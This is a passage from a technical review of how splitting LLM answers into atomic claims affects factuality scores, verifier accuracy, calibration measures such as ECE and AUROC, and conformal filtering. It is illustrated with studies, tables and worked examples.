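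Wanner and colleagues recommend removing claims that the source sentence doesn't support. Removing them raised the average FActScore by 2.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the decomposer. They conclude that these claims are probably less likely to have support in Wikipedia.

However, some of the increases are surprisingly large. With the WiCE prompt, the filter removed an average of only 0.2 of the 25.1 claims in each answer by Vicuna 13B, but the model's FActScore rose from 31.8% to 41.3%. If all the claims were pooled, removing so few could not raise their accuracy by even half a point.

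Refusals may explain much of this difference. The dataset includes replies in which a model apologized for having no information about the person, and the decomposers split these too. FActScore averages over answers, so a refusal with one or two meaningless claims can count as much as a full biography. With the FActScore prompt, the filter raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%, close to the 60.4% that Min and colleagues had reported after leaving refusals out. The score for Alpaca 7B hardly changed. Removing refusals before testing a filter for faithfulness would let researchers measure the two effects separately.

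Hu and colleagues compared decomposers by how they affected a fact-checker's verdict on a whole answer. One of their datasets contains 184 ChatGPT answers to questions about history, society and other general knowledge. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported answers. On these answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, it was 67.3% with VeriScore's prompt, 64.4% with WiCE's and 57.9% with FActScore's. Other verifiers gave different patterns.

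They then had a language model look for errors in each list of claims and rewrite the list if necessary. Balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for the FActScore prompt and from 67.3% to 68.3% for the VeriScore prompt. On a set of longer answers from Bing Chat, the gains were 6.8 and 1.0 points. The larger gains for FActScore's prompt suggest that extraction errors had caused many of the wrong verdicts. But the instructions also allowed the model to leave a text unsplit, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer claims. On the general-knowledge answers, the verifier had already reached 65.3% by checking each answer without splitting it.

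### An experiment for calibration

None of these swaps measured the answering model's confidence, so they can't show how ECE or AUROC would change. Bouchard and colleagues came closer when they compared claims with sentences, using the same answers and signals and reporting both measures. But their claims and sentences differ in more than size, as noted earlier.

A more direct experiment would apply several decomposers to the same answers and score every resulting claim with several confidence signals. Every condition would use the same saved answers, token probabilities and resampled answers, along with the same verifier, evidence and rules about context. Useful signals would include one based on the original words, one based on agreement with resampled answers and one obtained by asking the model about the rewritten claim, since extraction errors affect each differently.

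A test that swaps the decomposer should vary the prompt and the model separately. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-8B as the decomposer, the number of claims per Bing Chat answer rose from 58 to 73 with the FActScore prompt but fell from 18 to 12 with the WiCE prompt. Each combination of prompt and model also needs more than one run if the decomposer samples its output. Wanner and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which the same sentence can produce different claims each time.

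To separate the decomposer's errors from the model's, annotators would label the statements in the original answers before seeing any extracted claims. The researchers would then link each claim to the statement it came from. Let *s* and *z* be the extracted claim's score and label, and *s\** and *z\** the score and label of the original statement. With bars for averages over the extracted claims,

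$$\bar s - \bar z = (\bar s - \bar s^*) + (\bar s^* - \bar z^*) + (\bar z^* - \bar z).$$

The first term is the change in confidence caused by rewriting, the middle term is the gap between confidence and accuracy for what the model wrote, and the last term is the change in the correctness labels, including any verifier errors. For example, suppose the extracted claims have an average confidence of 0.78 and 74% are correct, while the original statements have an average confidence of 0.80 and 79% are correct. The measured gap is 0.04, made up of −0.02 from the change in confidence, 0.01 from the gap in the original statements and 0.05 from the change in labels. Most of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from extraction or verification.

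This calculation uses average gaps, so it doesn't explain ECE exactly. It also counts a statement five times if the decomposer splits it into five claims. Giving every original statement the same total weight would remove that effect. Omitted statements and invented claims can't be linked to a counterpart, so researchers would have to report them separately.

It would also help to calculate ECE and AUROC on the facts that every decomposer extracted. Differences on this shared set would come from the wording and size of the claims, while further differences on the full lists would come from which facts each decomposer included. The shared facts are probably easier than average, so these results shouldn't replace those for the full lists.

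The experiment wouldn't need to be very large, because every decomposer splits the same answers. If the difference between two decomposers' average gaps has a standard deviation of 0.10 across answers, 400 answers would give a 95% interval of about ±0.01 for the average difference. To get intervals for ECE and AUROC, the researchers could resample whole answers, keeping all the decomposers' claims from each answer together.

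## How the split changes the correctness labels

The same verifier can label one decomposer's claims more accurately than another's, because it judges different text each time. If it makes more mistakes on one set of claims, the measured calibration differs between the two sets even when the answering model's confidence is equally reliable on both.

### Which verifiers benefit from splitting

Hu and colleagues also compared three verifiers on split and unsplit text. The verifiers were AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another; MiniCheck, a larger model of the same kind with seven billion parameters; and GPT-4o-mini with examples in its prompt. The system searched for evidence for each claim separately, and the verifier gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The whole text counted as supported if the harmonic mean of these scores was above 0.5.

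The table shows balanced accuracy for single statements from Wikipedia, which average 34 tokens, and for the ChatGPT answers from the previous section, which average 67. It repeats the GPT-4o-mini figures for comparison.

| Text and verifier | Not split | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia statements, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia statements, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
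| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim can introduce an extraction error or a bad search result. A strong verifier gains little from the simpler text, so the extra errors can outweigh the benefit. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which splitting improved ChatGPT's fact-checking but made GPT-4's worse.

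The pattern is plausible, but AlignScore gains only two points, which leaves it barely above the 50% expected by chance. MiniCheck also verifies the Wikipedia statements well but the ChatGPT answers poorly, so a verifier's strength depends on the text as well as the model.

Splitting may also have made some verifiers more lenient and others stricter. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy changed by at most about two points, but its F1 rose from 48.1% to between 67.5% and 68.1%. If "supported" is the positive class, as is usual, this would happen if MiniCheck accepted many more answers, both true and false. GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 71.6% to 54.3% with the FActScore prompt, which suggests that it accepted fewer. Such shifts change the measured accuracy of the answers, and therefore how overconfident the answering model appears.

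These results are for whole texts, so they don't directly show how accurate the claim labels are. Suppose a verifier is right about 80% of unsplit texts and 90% of single claims. If each text contains four claims and errors are independent, it labels all four correctly in only 66% of texts. Splitting would then improve the claim labels, even though it might make the verdict on the whole text worse.

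### Claim size and the verifier's confidence

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured how verifiers respond to claim size. They define

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of atomic facts in the claim}).$$

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, a claim with two facts has 1, and a claim with four has 2. Lu and colleagues took the facts that human annotators extracted for FActScore and merged them in pairs until some claims contained 16 facts. They also split single facts into partly trivial claims, such as "String exists" for a poetry collection called *The String*, and gave these an atomicity of −1.

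For each size, they measured the verifier's confidence in its own verdict:

$$\text{Conf}(c) = |P(\text{True} \mid c) - P(\text{False} \mid c)|.$$

The verifier's confidence in its label is different from the answering model's confidence in the claim. Suppose the answering model gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that Mara Lind was elected in 1987, and the verifier finds a record that gives the year as 1989. If the verifier assigns 0.97 to "False" and 0.03 to "True", its confidence is the difference, 0.94. A calibration measurement compares the answering model's 0.6 with the verifier's "False" label and doesn't use the 0.94.

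The claim size that produced the highest verifier confidence varied between verifiers. With retrieved evidence, it was one fact for Llama-3-8B, two for an instruction-tuned Llama-7B, and four for a T5 model fine-tuned on FActScore data. Changing a verifier's prompt could also change this size. Across all conditions, verifier confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88.

Lu and colleagues used this relationship to train a small network (4.73 million parameters) that either keeps each claim whole or has a language model split it in two. The reward for a split is the verifier's average confidence in the new claims minus its confidence in the original. If a claim with a confidence of 0.5 becomes two claims with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the reward is 0.2. The network processes larger claims first and stops when it selects no more claims to split.

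For merged claims from PerplexityAI's answers, the network's splits improved confidence and raised accuracy by 0.12 on average. The results for ChatGPT's answers were quite different. This table covers claims with four facts, using Llama-3-8B as the verifier. The ranges are for four existing prompts.

| What the verifier received | Confidence, existing prompts | Confidence, trained network | Accuracy, existing prompts | Accuracy, trained network |
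|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and retrieved evidence | 0.547–0.639 | 0.644 | 0.809–0.887 | 0.652 |
| Claim and example verdicts | 0.665–0.744 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.750 |
| Claim only | 0.507–0.553 | 0.583 | 0.800–0.835 | 0.509 |

The trained network had the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy in every row. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for confidence doesn't always improve accuracy, and they attribute this to the verifier's limited ability, since ChatGPT's claims were more complex and harder to check.

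The high accuracies for the existing prompts may also be misleading. Six of the 12 are exactly 0.835. In this experiment, a merged claim counted as true only if the verifier accepted every part. A verifier that rejected at least one part of every claim would label them all false, and its accuracy would equal the share of merged claims that really were false. Identical scores from several decomposers suggest this happened, in which case 0.835 doesn't show the verifier could tell true claims from false ones.

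### How the verdicts are combined

The rule for combining the verdicts can matter as much as the split. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its errors are independent, and each text contains three claims.

| Rule for the whole text | Accepts texts with three true claims | Accepts texts with one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97% | 85% |
| Reject if any claim fails | 73% | 16% |

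A majority vote misses most texts with one error, while the stricter rule rejects more than a quarter of the completely correct texts.

This matters for interpreting *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), which reports that splitting improved accuracy on five fact-checking benchmarks. Its system prompts a language model to split a sentence, checks for merged claims, repeated claims, and missing names or numbers, and tries to repair any problems. In the fact-checking experiment, Qwen3-8B split the text and a fine-tuned version of the same model judged the claims.

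| Benchmark | Not split | CREDENCE | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

The gains range from 0.2 percentage points on FEVER to 25.8 on SciFact. They are largest where the verifier did worst without splitting, which fits the pattern Hu and colleagues found. The FActScore prompt reduced accuracy on three of the five benchmarks, so the choice of decomposer mattered.

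The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how the system combines verdicts. In the description of the experiment, the final verdict is the majority label. In the explanation of the SciFact results, which explicitly rules out a majority vote, one refuted claim makes the whole text refuted. If no claim is refuted but at least one is uncertain, the text is uncertain. Otherwise, it is supported.

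The paper's example works only with the second rule. The system splits a statement about the effects of a gene variant on neurons into three claims. The verifier supports two and refutes the third, and the paper gives "refuted" as the final verdict. A majority vote would have supported the statement.

If the system did use the stricter rule, some of the gain on SciFact could come from refuting more statements. SciFact has 124 refuted statements and 64 supported ones, so a system that refuted everything would be right 66% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the verifier without splitting. CREDENCE's 79.9% is well above both figures, so refuting more statements can't explain the whole result. Publishing separate accuracy figures for supported and refuted statements would help show whether it explains part of the gain.

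Tran and colleagues also left out the PubHealth statements labelled "unproven" or "mixture", about 44% of the test set. Splitting should make the most difference for partly true statements, and the choice of rule matters most for them.

### Splitting or a more detailed prompt

Prompts that tell a verifier to split a text often also tell it to check the text more carefully. To separate these effects, Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared similarly detailed prompts. One told the model to split an answer into claims and check each against a reference answer. Another gave it a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported details, and told it not to split the answer. A third told it to split the reference and check whether the answer covered each part.

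The model had to classify each answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. For TruthfulQA, half of the answers were copies of the reference and the rest were incorrect, typically common misconceptions. For ASQA, whose ambiguous questions have several correct answers, half of the answers were copies of the reference and the rest contained only the first half of the correct answers. Each dataset had 400 examples.

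| Model | TruthfulQA, answer split | TruthfulQA, rubric | ASQA, answer split | ASQA, rubric | ASQA, reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 96.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3% | 93.0% | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 94.5% | 71.5% | 81.0% | not tested |

Splitting the answer did worse than the rubric on ASQA because the model could confirm every claim in an answer without detecting what was missing. GPT-4.1 labeled only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when the answer was split, compared with 87% when the reference was split.

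The ASQA result is weak evidence about calibration for individual claims, because a claim can be true even if the answer leaves something out. TruthfulQA is more relevant, since the model had to recognize false statements. With a comparably detailed rubric, splitting improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by only 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the four models. However, the verifiers had little room to improve, and the experiment didn't include separate searches for evidence about each claim, which could be an important benefit of splitting.

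The output format may also matter. On 50 ASQA examples, Zhang gave the models the rubric but asked them to list claims in the split prompt's output format. Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 88% with the ordinary rubric and 78% with the split prompt. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, at 62%, 72% and 58%. Much of the difference between the ordinary rubric and the split prompt on ASQA may therefore come from having to list claims. Each example changes these figures by two points, so the evidence is tentative.

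Changing the standard for a correct label can reverse the ranking of splitting and the rubric. Zhang labelled 60 examples by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that the original labels treated as incomplete. One of these answers gave the date the US states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date Congress passed it. Under the original labels, the rubric did better than splitting for GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Under Zhang's labels, splitting did slightly better for all three models tested. The differences were only one or two examples, and one person wrote all the labels.

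### What random label errors do to ECE

Suppose a verifier gives the wrong label to a share *e* of claims, and a claim's score and truth don't affect the chance of an error. In a bin where a share *q* of the claims is true, the verifier labels *q*(1 − *e*) correct because they are true and (1 − *q*)*e* correct by mistake. The measured accuracy is

$$q_{\text{obs}} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e = e + (1-2e)q.$$

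If the verifier gets 10% of labels wrong, a bin with a true accuracy of 0.95 has a measured accuracy of 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.86. Perfectly calibrated scores of 0.95 therefore look overconfident by 0.09. At the bottom of the scale, claims with a true accuracy of 0.05 have a measured accuracy of 0.14, so calibrated scores look underconfident by the same amount.

Real verifiers may be more likely to accept false claims than to reject true ones. Let α be the share of true claims they reject and β the share of false claims they accept. Then

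$$q_{\text{obs}} = \beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)q.$$

The table compares random errors of 10% with a lenient verifier that rejects only 2% of true claims but accepts 40% of false ones.

| True accuracy and confidence | Measured accuracy, 10% random errors | Measured accuracy, lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

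If each row contains the same number of claims, the ECE of these perfectly calibrated scores is 0.06 with random errors and 0.19 with the lenient verifier. Label errors can also hide poor calibration. A model that gives a score of 0.86 to claims that are true 95% of the time is underconfident, but it looks perfectly calibrated when 10% of the labels are wrong.

Different decomposers can produce different values of α and β. Vague claims may raise β, while added details may raise α. Researchers can estimate both rates by having people label a sample of the claims from each decomposer. They can then correct the measured accuracy with

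$$q = \frac{q_{\text{obs}} - \beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

This works only if the rates are similar across bins. It also amplifies sampling error, by a factor of 1.25 when α and β are both 0.1.

### What random label errors do to AUROC

Amit and colleagues built SALT from exact answers partly to avoid label errors, which move AUROC towards 0.5. The effect is clearest for a signal that ranks every true claim above every false one.

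If half of the claims are true and 10% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect signal has a measured AUROC of only 0.90. The group labelled correct is 90% true, and the group labelled incorrect is 10% true. If one claim is drawn at random from each group, both labels are right in 81% of cases, and the signal ranks the claim labelled correct higher. In 1% of cases both labels are wrong, and the signal ranks the claim labelled correct lower. In the remaining 18%, both claims are true or both are false, and the signal has a one-half chance of ranking the claim labelled correct higher. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

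The loss is larger when most claims are true. Suppose there are 1,000 claims, 720 of them true, and the signal has a true AUROC of 0.80. With 10% of the labels wrong, the groups are:

| Label | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 648 | 28 | 676 |
| Incorrect | 72 | 252 | 324 |

Among pairs with one claim from each group, the labels are both right in (648/676) × (252/324), or 74.6%, and both wrong in (28/676) × (72/324), or 0.9%. The other 24.5% contain two true or two false claims. If the label errors are independent of the scores, the measured AUROC is

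$$0.746 \times 0.80 + 0.009 \times 0.20 + 0.245 \times 0.50 \approx 0.72.$$

In general, if *a* is the share of true claims in the group labelled correct and *b* is their share in the group labelled incorrect,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{obs}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a-b)\bigl(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr).$$

The next table uses the same error rate of 10% throughout.

| Claims that are true | Measured AUROC if really 1.00 | Measured AUROC if really 0.80 |
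|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 72% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

When 90% of claims are true, half of the claims labelled incorrect are true. A decomposer that adds many easy claims could therefore make AUROC more sensitive to label errors, although the labelling error rate might fall because easy claims are simpler to verify.

On a single list of claims, random label errors reduce the differences between signals but don't change their order, because *a* and *b* are the same for every signal. The order can change when the lists come from different decomposers, because *a* and *b* can then differ. Suppose 72% of the claims in each list are true. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.82 has a measured AUROC of 0.736 if 10% of the labels are wrong. A signal with a true AUROC of 0.78 has a measured AUROC of 0.741 if only 5% are wrong, so the worse signal appears slightly better.

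### Label errors that depend on confidence

Label errors are more misleading when they depend on something that also affects the confidence score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call this a mutual bias in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* and prove that it can change which signals appear best. They describe AUROC under random errors as noisy but unbiased. This is true of comparisons between signals, but the AUROC values themselves are systematically too low, as calculated above.

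Their main example is length. Multiplying token probabilities usually gives longer answers lower confidence, and ROUGE-L F1, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference, also tends to penalize long answers. If a correct answer contains extra words, it may get low confidence and the overlap measure may wrongly label it incorrect, which makes the low confidence look justified.

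Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence signals with seven ways of labelling answers, using four language models and four sets of questions. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. Changing the labelling method changed the ranking of the signals. Signals based only on an answer's length were competitive when the labels were based on shared words or on similarity between text embeddings, but came last when language models labelled the answers. The language models' labels also agreed better with the human labels.

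An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of the claims are short and half are long, and half of the claims in each group are true. One signal gives every short claim a high score and every long claim a low one, so its AUROC against the correct labels is 0.50. Another signal ignores length and gives a high score to 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its AUROC is 0.70. The verifier rejects some true long claims but makes no other mistakes.

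| True long claims rejected | Measured AUROC, length signal | Measured AUROC, useful signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 |

With enough of these mistakes, the useless signal scores higher than the useful one. A 70% rejection rate is extreme, but even the rate in the middle row reduces the difference between the signals from 0.20 to 0.07.

Santilli and colleagues tested complete answers, not extracted claims, but a decomposer could create the same problem. Adding an identifying detail, such as a birth year, can lower the product of a claim's token probabilities and also lead the verifier to reject the claim. Together, these effects would make a signal based on that product look better at detecting errors than it is.

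Obscure subjects could similarly favor signals based on resampled answers. A model's answers about a little-known person may disagree even about facts that the original answer got right. If the verifier can't find evidence for those facts, it will label them incorrect, and the low agreement will seem to have correctly predicted an error. This risk is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it.

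Language models have biases of their own, so using one as the verifier doesn't remove the problem. Santilli and colleagues are particularly concerned about cases where the same model also provides the confidence signal. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a confidence of 0.9, but only 75 are true. If the verifier makes some of the same errors and accepts all 75 true claims plus 15 of the 25 false ones, the measured accuracy is 90% and the model looks perfectly calibrated.

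Checking a random sample of labels may miss this if most claims in the sample have middling scores. Researchers can catch it more reliably by checking labels from every confidence range, separately for short and long claims, and comparing the verifier's error rates. They can also calculate the AUROC of claim length alone, using both human and machine labels. If length predicts the machine labels much better than the human labels, the comparison probably favors signals that depend on length.

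## Using extracted claims to recalibrate, filter and train

Besides measuring calibration with labelled claims, a developer can use them to correct a system's confidence scores, decide which claims to remove from an answer, or train a model. Each use relies on claims from a particular decomposer, and the result may not work for claims from another.

### Correcting the scores

Abbasli and colleagues correct claim scores with temperature scaling or Platt scaling, which they fit on labelled claims held out from the test. Both methods change the log-odds of a score *s*, where logit(*s*) = ln[*s*/(1 − *s*)]:

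$$s_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad s_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr).$$

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A temperature *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, so with *T* = 2 a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling has two parameters, one of which, *b*, can shift all the scores up or down.

GPT-4o-mini extracts the claims under the 15-word limit. The limit is meant to discourage merged claims, but some still fit, such as "Mara Lind was elected in 1987 and left in 1995," which has ten words. Abbasli and colleagues inspected 50 examples and estimate that extraction errors affect at most 8% to 12% of claims.

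The table compares their method with scores for the whole answer, using GPT-4o. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a score and its label, so lower is better.

| Questions and method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, whole answer | 0.090 | 0.163 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA, whole answer with temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA, claims | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 |
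| TruthfulQA, whole answer | 0.277 | 0.113 | 0.408 |
| TruthfulQA, whole answer with temperature scaling | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| TruthfulQA, claims | 0.412 | 0.330 | 0.370 |

On TriviaQA's ordinary trivia questions, the claim scores have an ECE close to zero, but they do worse at ranking than the whole-answer scores and have a higher Brier score. Giving every claim the same score, equal to the fraction of claims that are correct, brings the ECE to zero. With 70% of claims correct, the Brier score would be 0.21, about the same as the measured 0.208.

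An AUROC of 0.370 on TruthfulQA means that false claims tended to score higher than true ones. GPT-4o stated popular misconceptions confidently, and temperature scaling can't fix this because it preserves the order of the scores. Cross-examination, in which one model questions another about its answer, had an ECE of 0.112 on the same questions.

These results don't show how much splitting contributes. Abbasli and colleagues promise an ablation that separates the effect of decomposition from that of the verifier's strength, but the appendix sections they cite cover how much computation the method needs and the choice of α, the weight given to agreement between samples. Their results table also has no separate rows for claim scores before and after scaling. Some entries are puzzling. For example, GPT-4's AUROC on TruthfulQA rises from 0.833 to 0.916 after temperature scaling, which should leave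 AUROC unchanged. The two rows may not cover the same scores.

### Why a correction may not transfer

Suppose a decomposer extracts single facts. Those with a raw score of 0.9 are correct 80% of the time, and those with a raw score of 0.6 are correct 56% of the time. A temperature of about 1.6 corrects both groups. Another decomposer merges the same facts into pairs with equal scores. Each pair's raw score is the average of its two facts' scores, so it stays the same, but if the errors are independent, the pair is correct less often than a single fact.

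| Raw score | Corrected score, *T* = 1.6 | Accuracy, single facts | Accuracy, merged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 56% | 32% |

If the two groups of pairs are the same size, the old temperature gives the merged claims an ECE of 0.20. No other temperature could correct both groups, because a raw score above 0.5 always stays above 0.5 and the second group is correct only 32% of the time. Platt scaling could correct both, with *a* at about 0.75 and *b* at about −1.07, but only after refitting on merged claims. A decomposer that adds trivial claims would instead make the corrected scores too low.

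With reasoning models, the choice of text to split into claims matters a great deal. If DeepSeek-R1's working contains 19 intermediate claims scored 0.9 and its final answer scores 0.3, the mean is 0.87, which hides the low score of the only claim the reader asked for. A correction fitted on all 20 claims would also mostly reflect the intermediate steps. Abbasli and colleagues report consistent improvement when they extract claims from the final answer alone, but they give no figures.

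### Removing claims with a guarantee

Scaling leaves the answer unchanged, whereas the conformal factuality method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) removes low-scoring claims until all those left are true with a chosen probability. It needs a calibration set of *n* questions whose answers have already been split into claims, scored and labelled.

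For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes this threshold more simply as the highest score among the claims that the reference doesn't entail. An answer without false claims gets the lowest possible value. The method sorts the *n* values and takes the one in position

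$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where α is now the acceptable rate of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the threshold for new answers.

Suppose nine calibration answers have highest false scores of 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.72 and 0.85. For a target of 80%, *k* is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.72. The fine split of the sentence about Mara Lind had five claims. The filter keeps her election to the council (0.9), her service on it (0.9) and her nursing career (0.8). It removes the false claim that she was elected in 1987 (0.6) and the true claim that she served until 1995 (0.7). A language model then merges the remaining claims into prose.

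The proof uses only the order of the values. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions among all ten values. In eight of those positions it isn't above the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim. In general,

$$P(\text{every kept claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If there are no ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). The result requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Errors within an answer can depend on each other in any way, because the proof compares whole answers rather than individual claims.

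### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the complete list of kept claims, averaged over questions and over possible calibration sets. It doesn't mean that each kept claim has an 80% chance of being true, or that the 80% holds for a particular question or topic. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the rate for one group of users may differ a lot from the target. With a single fixed calibration set, the rate can also miss the target by chance. When they repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, the rate varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

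What counts as "true" depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims by hand, counting subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as failures. If they had labelled either group differently, the guarantee would cover different statements.

The guarantee covers the final prose only if merging the kept claims adds and removes nothing. For example, if the kept claims are that Lind was a nurse and that she was elected, the merged text could be "After working as a nurse, she was elected", which asserts an order of events that nobody scored or labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing readers the list of claims beside the text.

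GPT-4 wrote, split, scored and merged the answers in the experiments. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly a quarter to 80% and kept about half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, filtering raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed about a quarter of the claims.

A weaker version of the method guarantees that at least a chosen share of the kept claims, such as 70%, is true. It depends even more directly on the decomposer. An answer with one true and one false claim fails the 70% standard, but it passes if the decomposer splits the true claim into four, because four of the five claims are then true. Mohri and Hashimoto note that researchers have no agreed way to separate claims, and that without one it makes no sense to call a text 70% factual.

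### Finer splits and higher thresholds

One error can become several false claims. If Lind was never elected to anything, the sentence "Lind was elected to the city council in 1987" could produce three: that she was elected, that she was elected to the council, and that she was elected in 1987. The filter has to remove all three, so the threshold depends on the highest-scoring claim, which will often be the vaguest.

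Suppose the scores of false claims are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an answer has *f* false claims, the probability that they all score at most *t* is *tᶠ*. With a large calibration set, an 80% target therefore needs a threshold of 0.8^(1/*f*). Suppose also that true claims tend to score higher, each with probability 1 − *t*² of scoring above *t*.

| False claims per answer | Threshold for 80% | True claims kept | Answers with no false claim left if the threshold stays at 0.80 |
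|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 14% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 9% | 33% |

The guarantee still holds after a finer split if the developer fits a new threshold, but the filter then removes more true claims. If the developer fits the threshold with one decomposer and then switches to another (last column), the new answer's highest false score no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration values, so the proof doesn't apply. The filter might still meet its target by luck, for example if the switch reduces the number of false claims from five to one, which would leave the threshold stricter than necessary.

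Splitting an answer more finely can raise or lower the highest confidence score among its false claims. That score rises or stays the same if all the old false claims remain in the list, but it can fall if splitting replaces a false claim with a less confident one. Suppose a merged claim contains four true parts scored 0.95 each and a false year scored 0.4. A signal that averages these scores gives the merged claim 0.84. After splitting, the only false claim is the year, which scores 0.4.

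Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on systems that answer from reference documents. They found that the guarantee doesn't hold when the data change or when misleading material is added, and concluded that calibration data must closely match the conditions of use. Using a new decomposer also changes the data, even if the questions and answers stay the same.

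They also criticize the usual measure of success, which counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. They report the share of answers with at least one claim left and how often those answers are entirely correct.

### Claims that depend on each other

Mohri and Hashimoto's filter judges each claim separately, which can leave gaps in an argument. Suppose an answer states that Lind was elected in 1989, served for six years, and therefore left in 1995. If the filter removes the election year, the departure year may still be true, but the reader can no longer see where it came from. Removing a step from a mathematical proof can likewise leave the conclusion without support.

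*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters claims using a graph that links each claim to the claims it follows from. The filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps the earlier claims it depends on. If the graph meets certain conditions, the conformal guarantee then covers whether the remaining argument is coherent as well as true. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

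The decomposer also affects the graph. If it merges two steps of a proof into one claim, the graph no longer shows the link between them. If it splits the steps further, there are more links to identify and more chances to get one wrong.

### Filtering after several searches

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the filter to systems that search up to three times and use earlier results to write the next query. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets, randomly split 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

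Without filtering, 55.6% to 76.0% of the answers contained only supported claims. With a target of 95%, the figure rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but most answers lost nearly everything:

| Model and questions, 95% target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Kept claims that are supported | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 93.5% | 90.8% |
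| Llama, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 96.9% | 95.1% |

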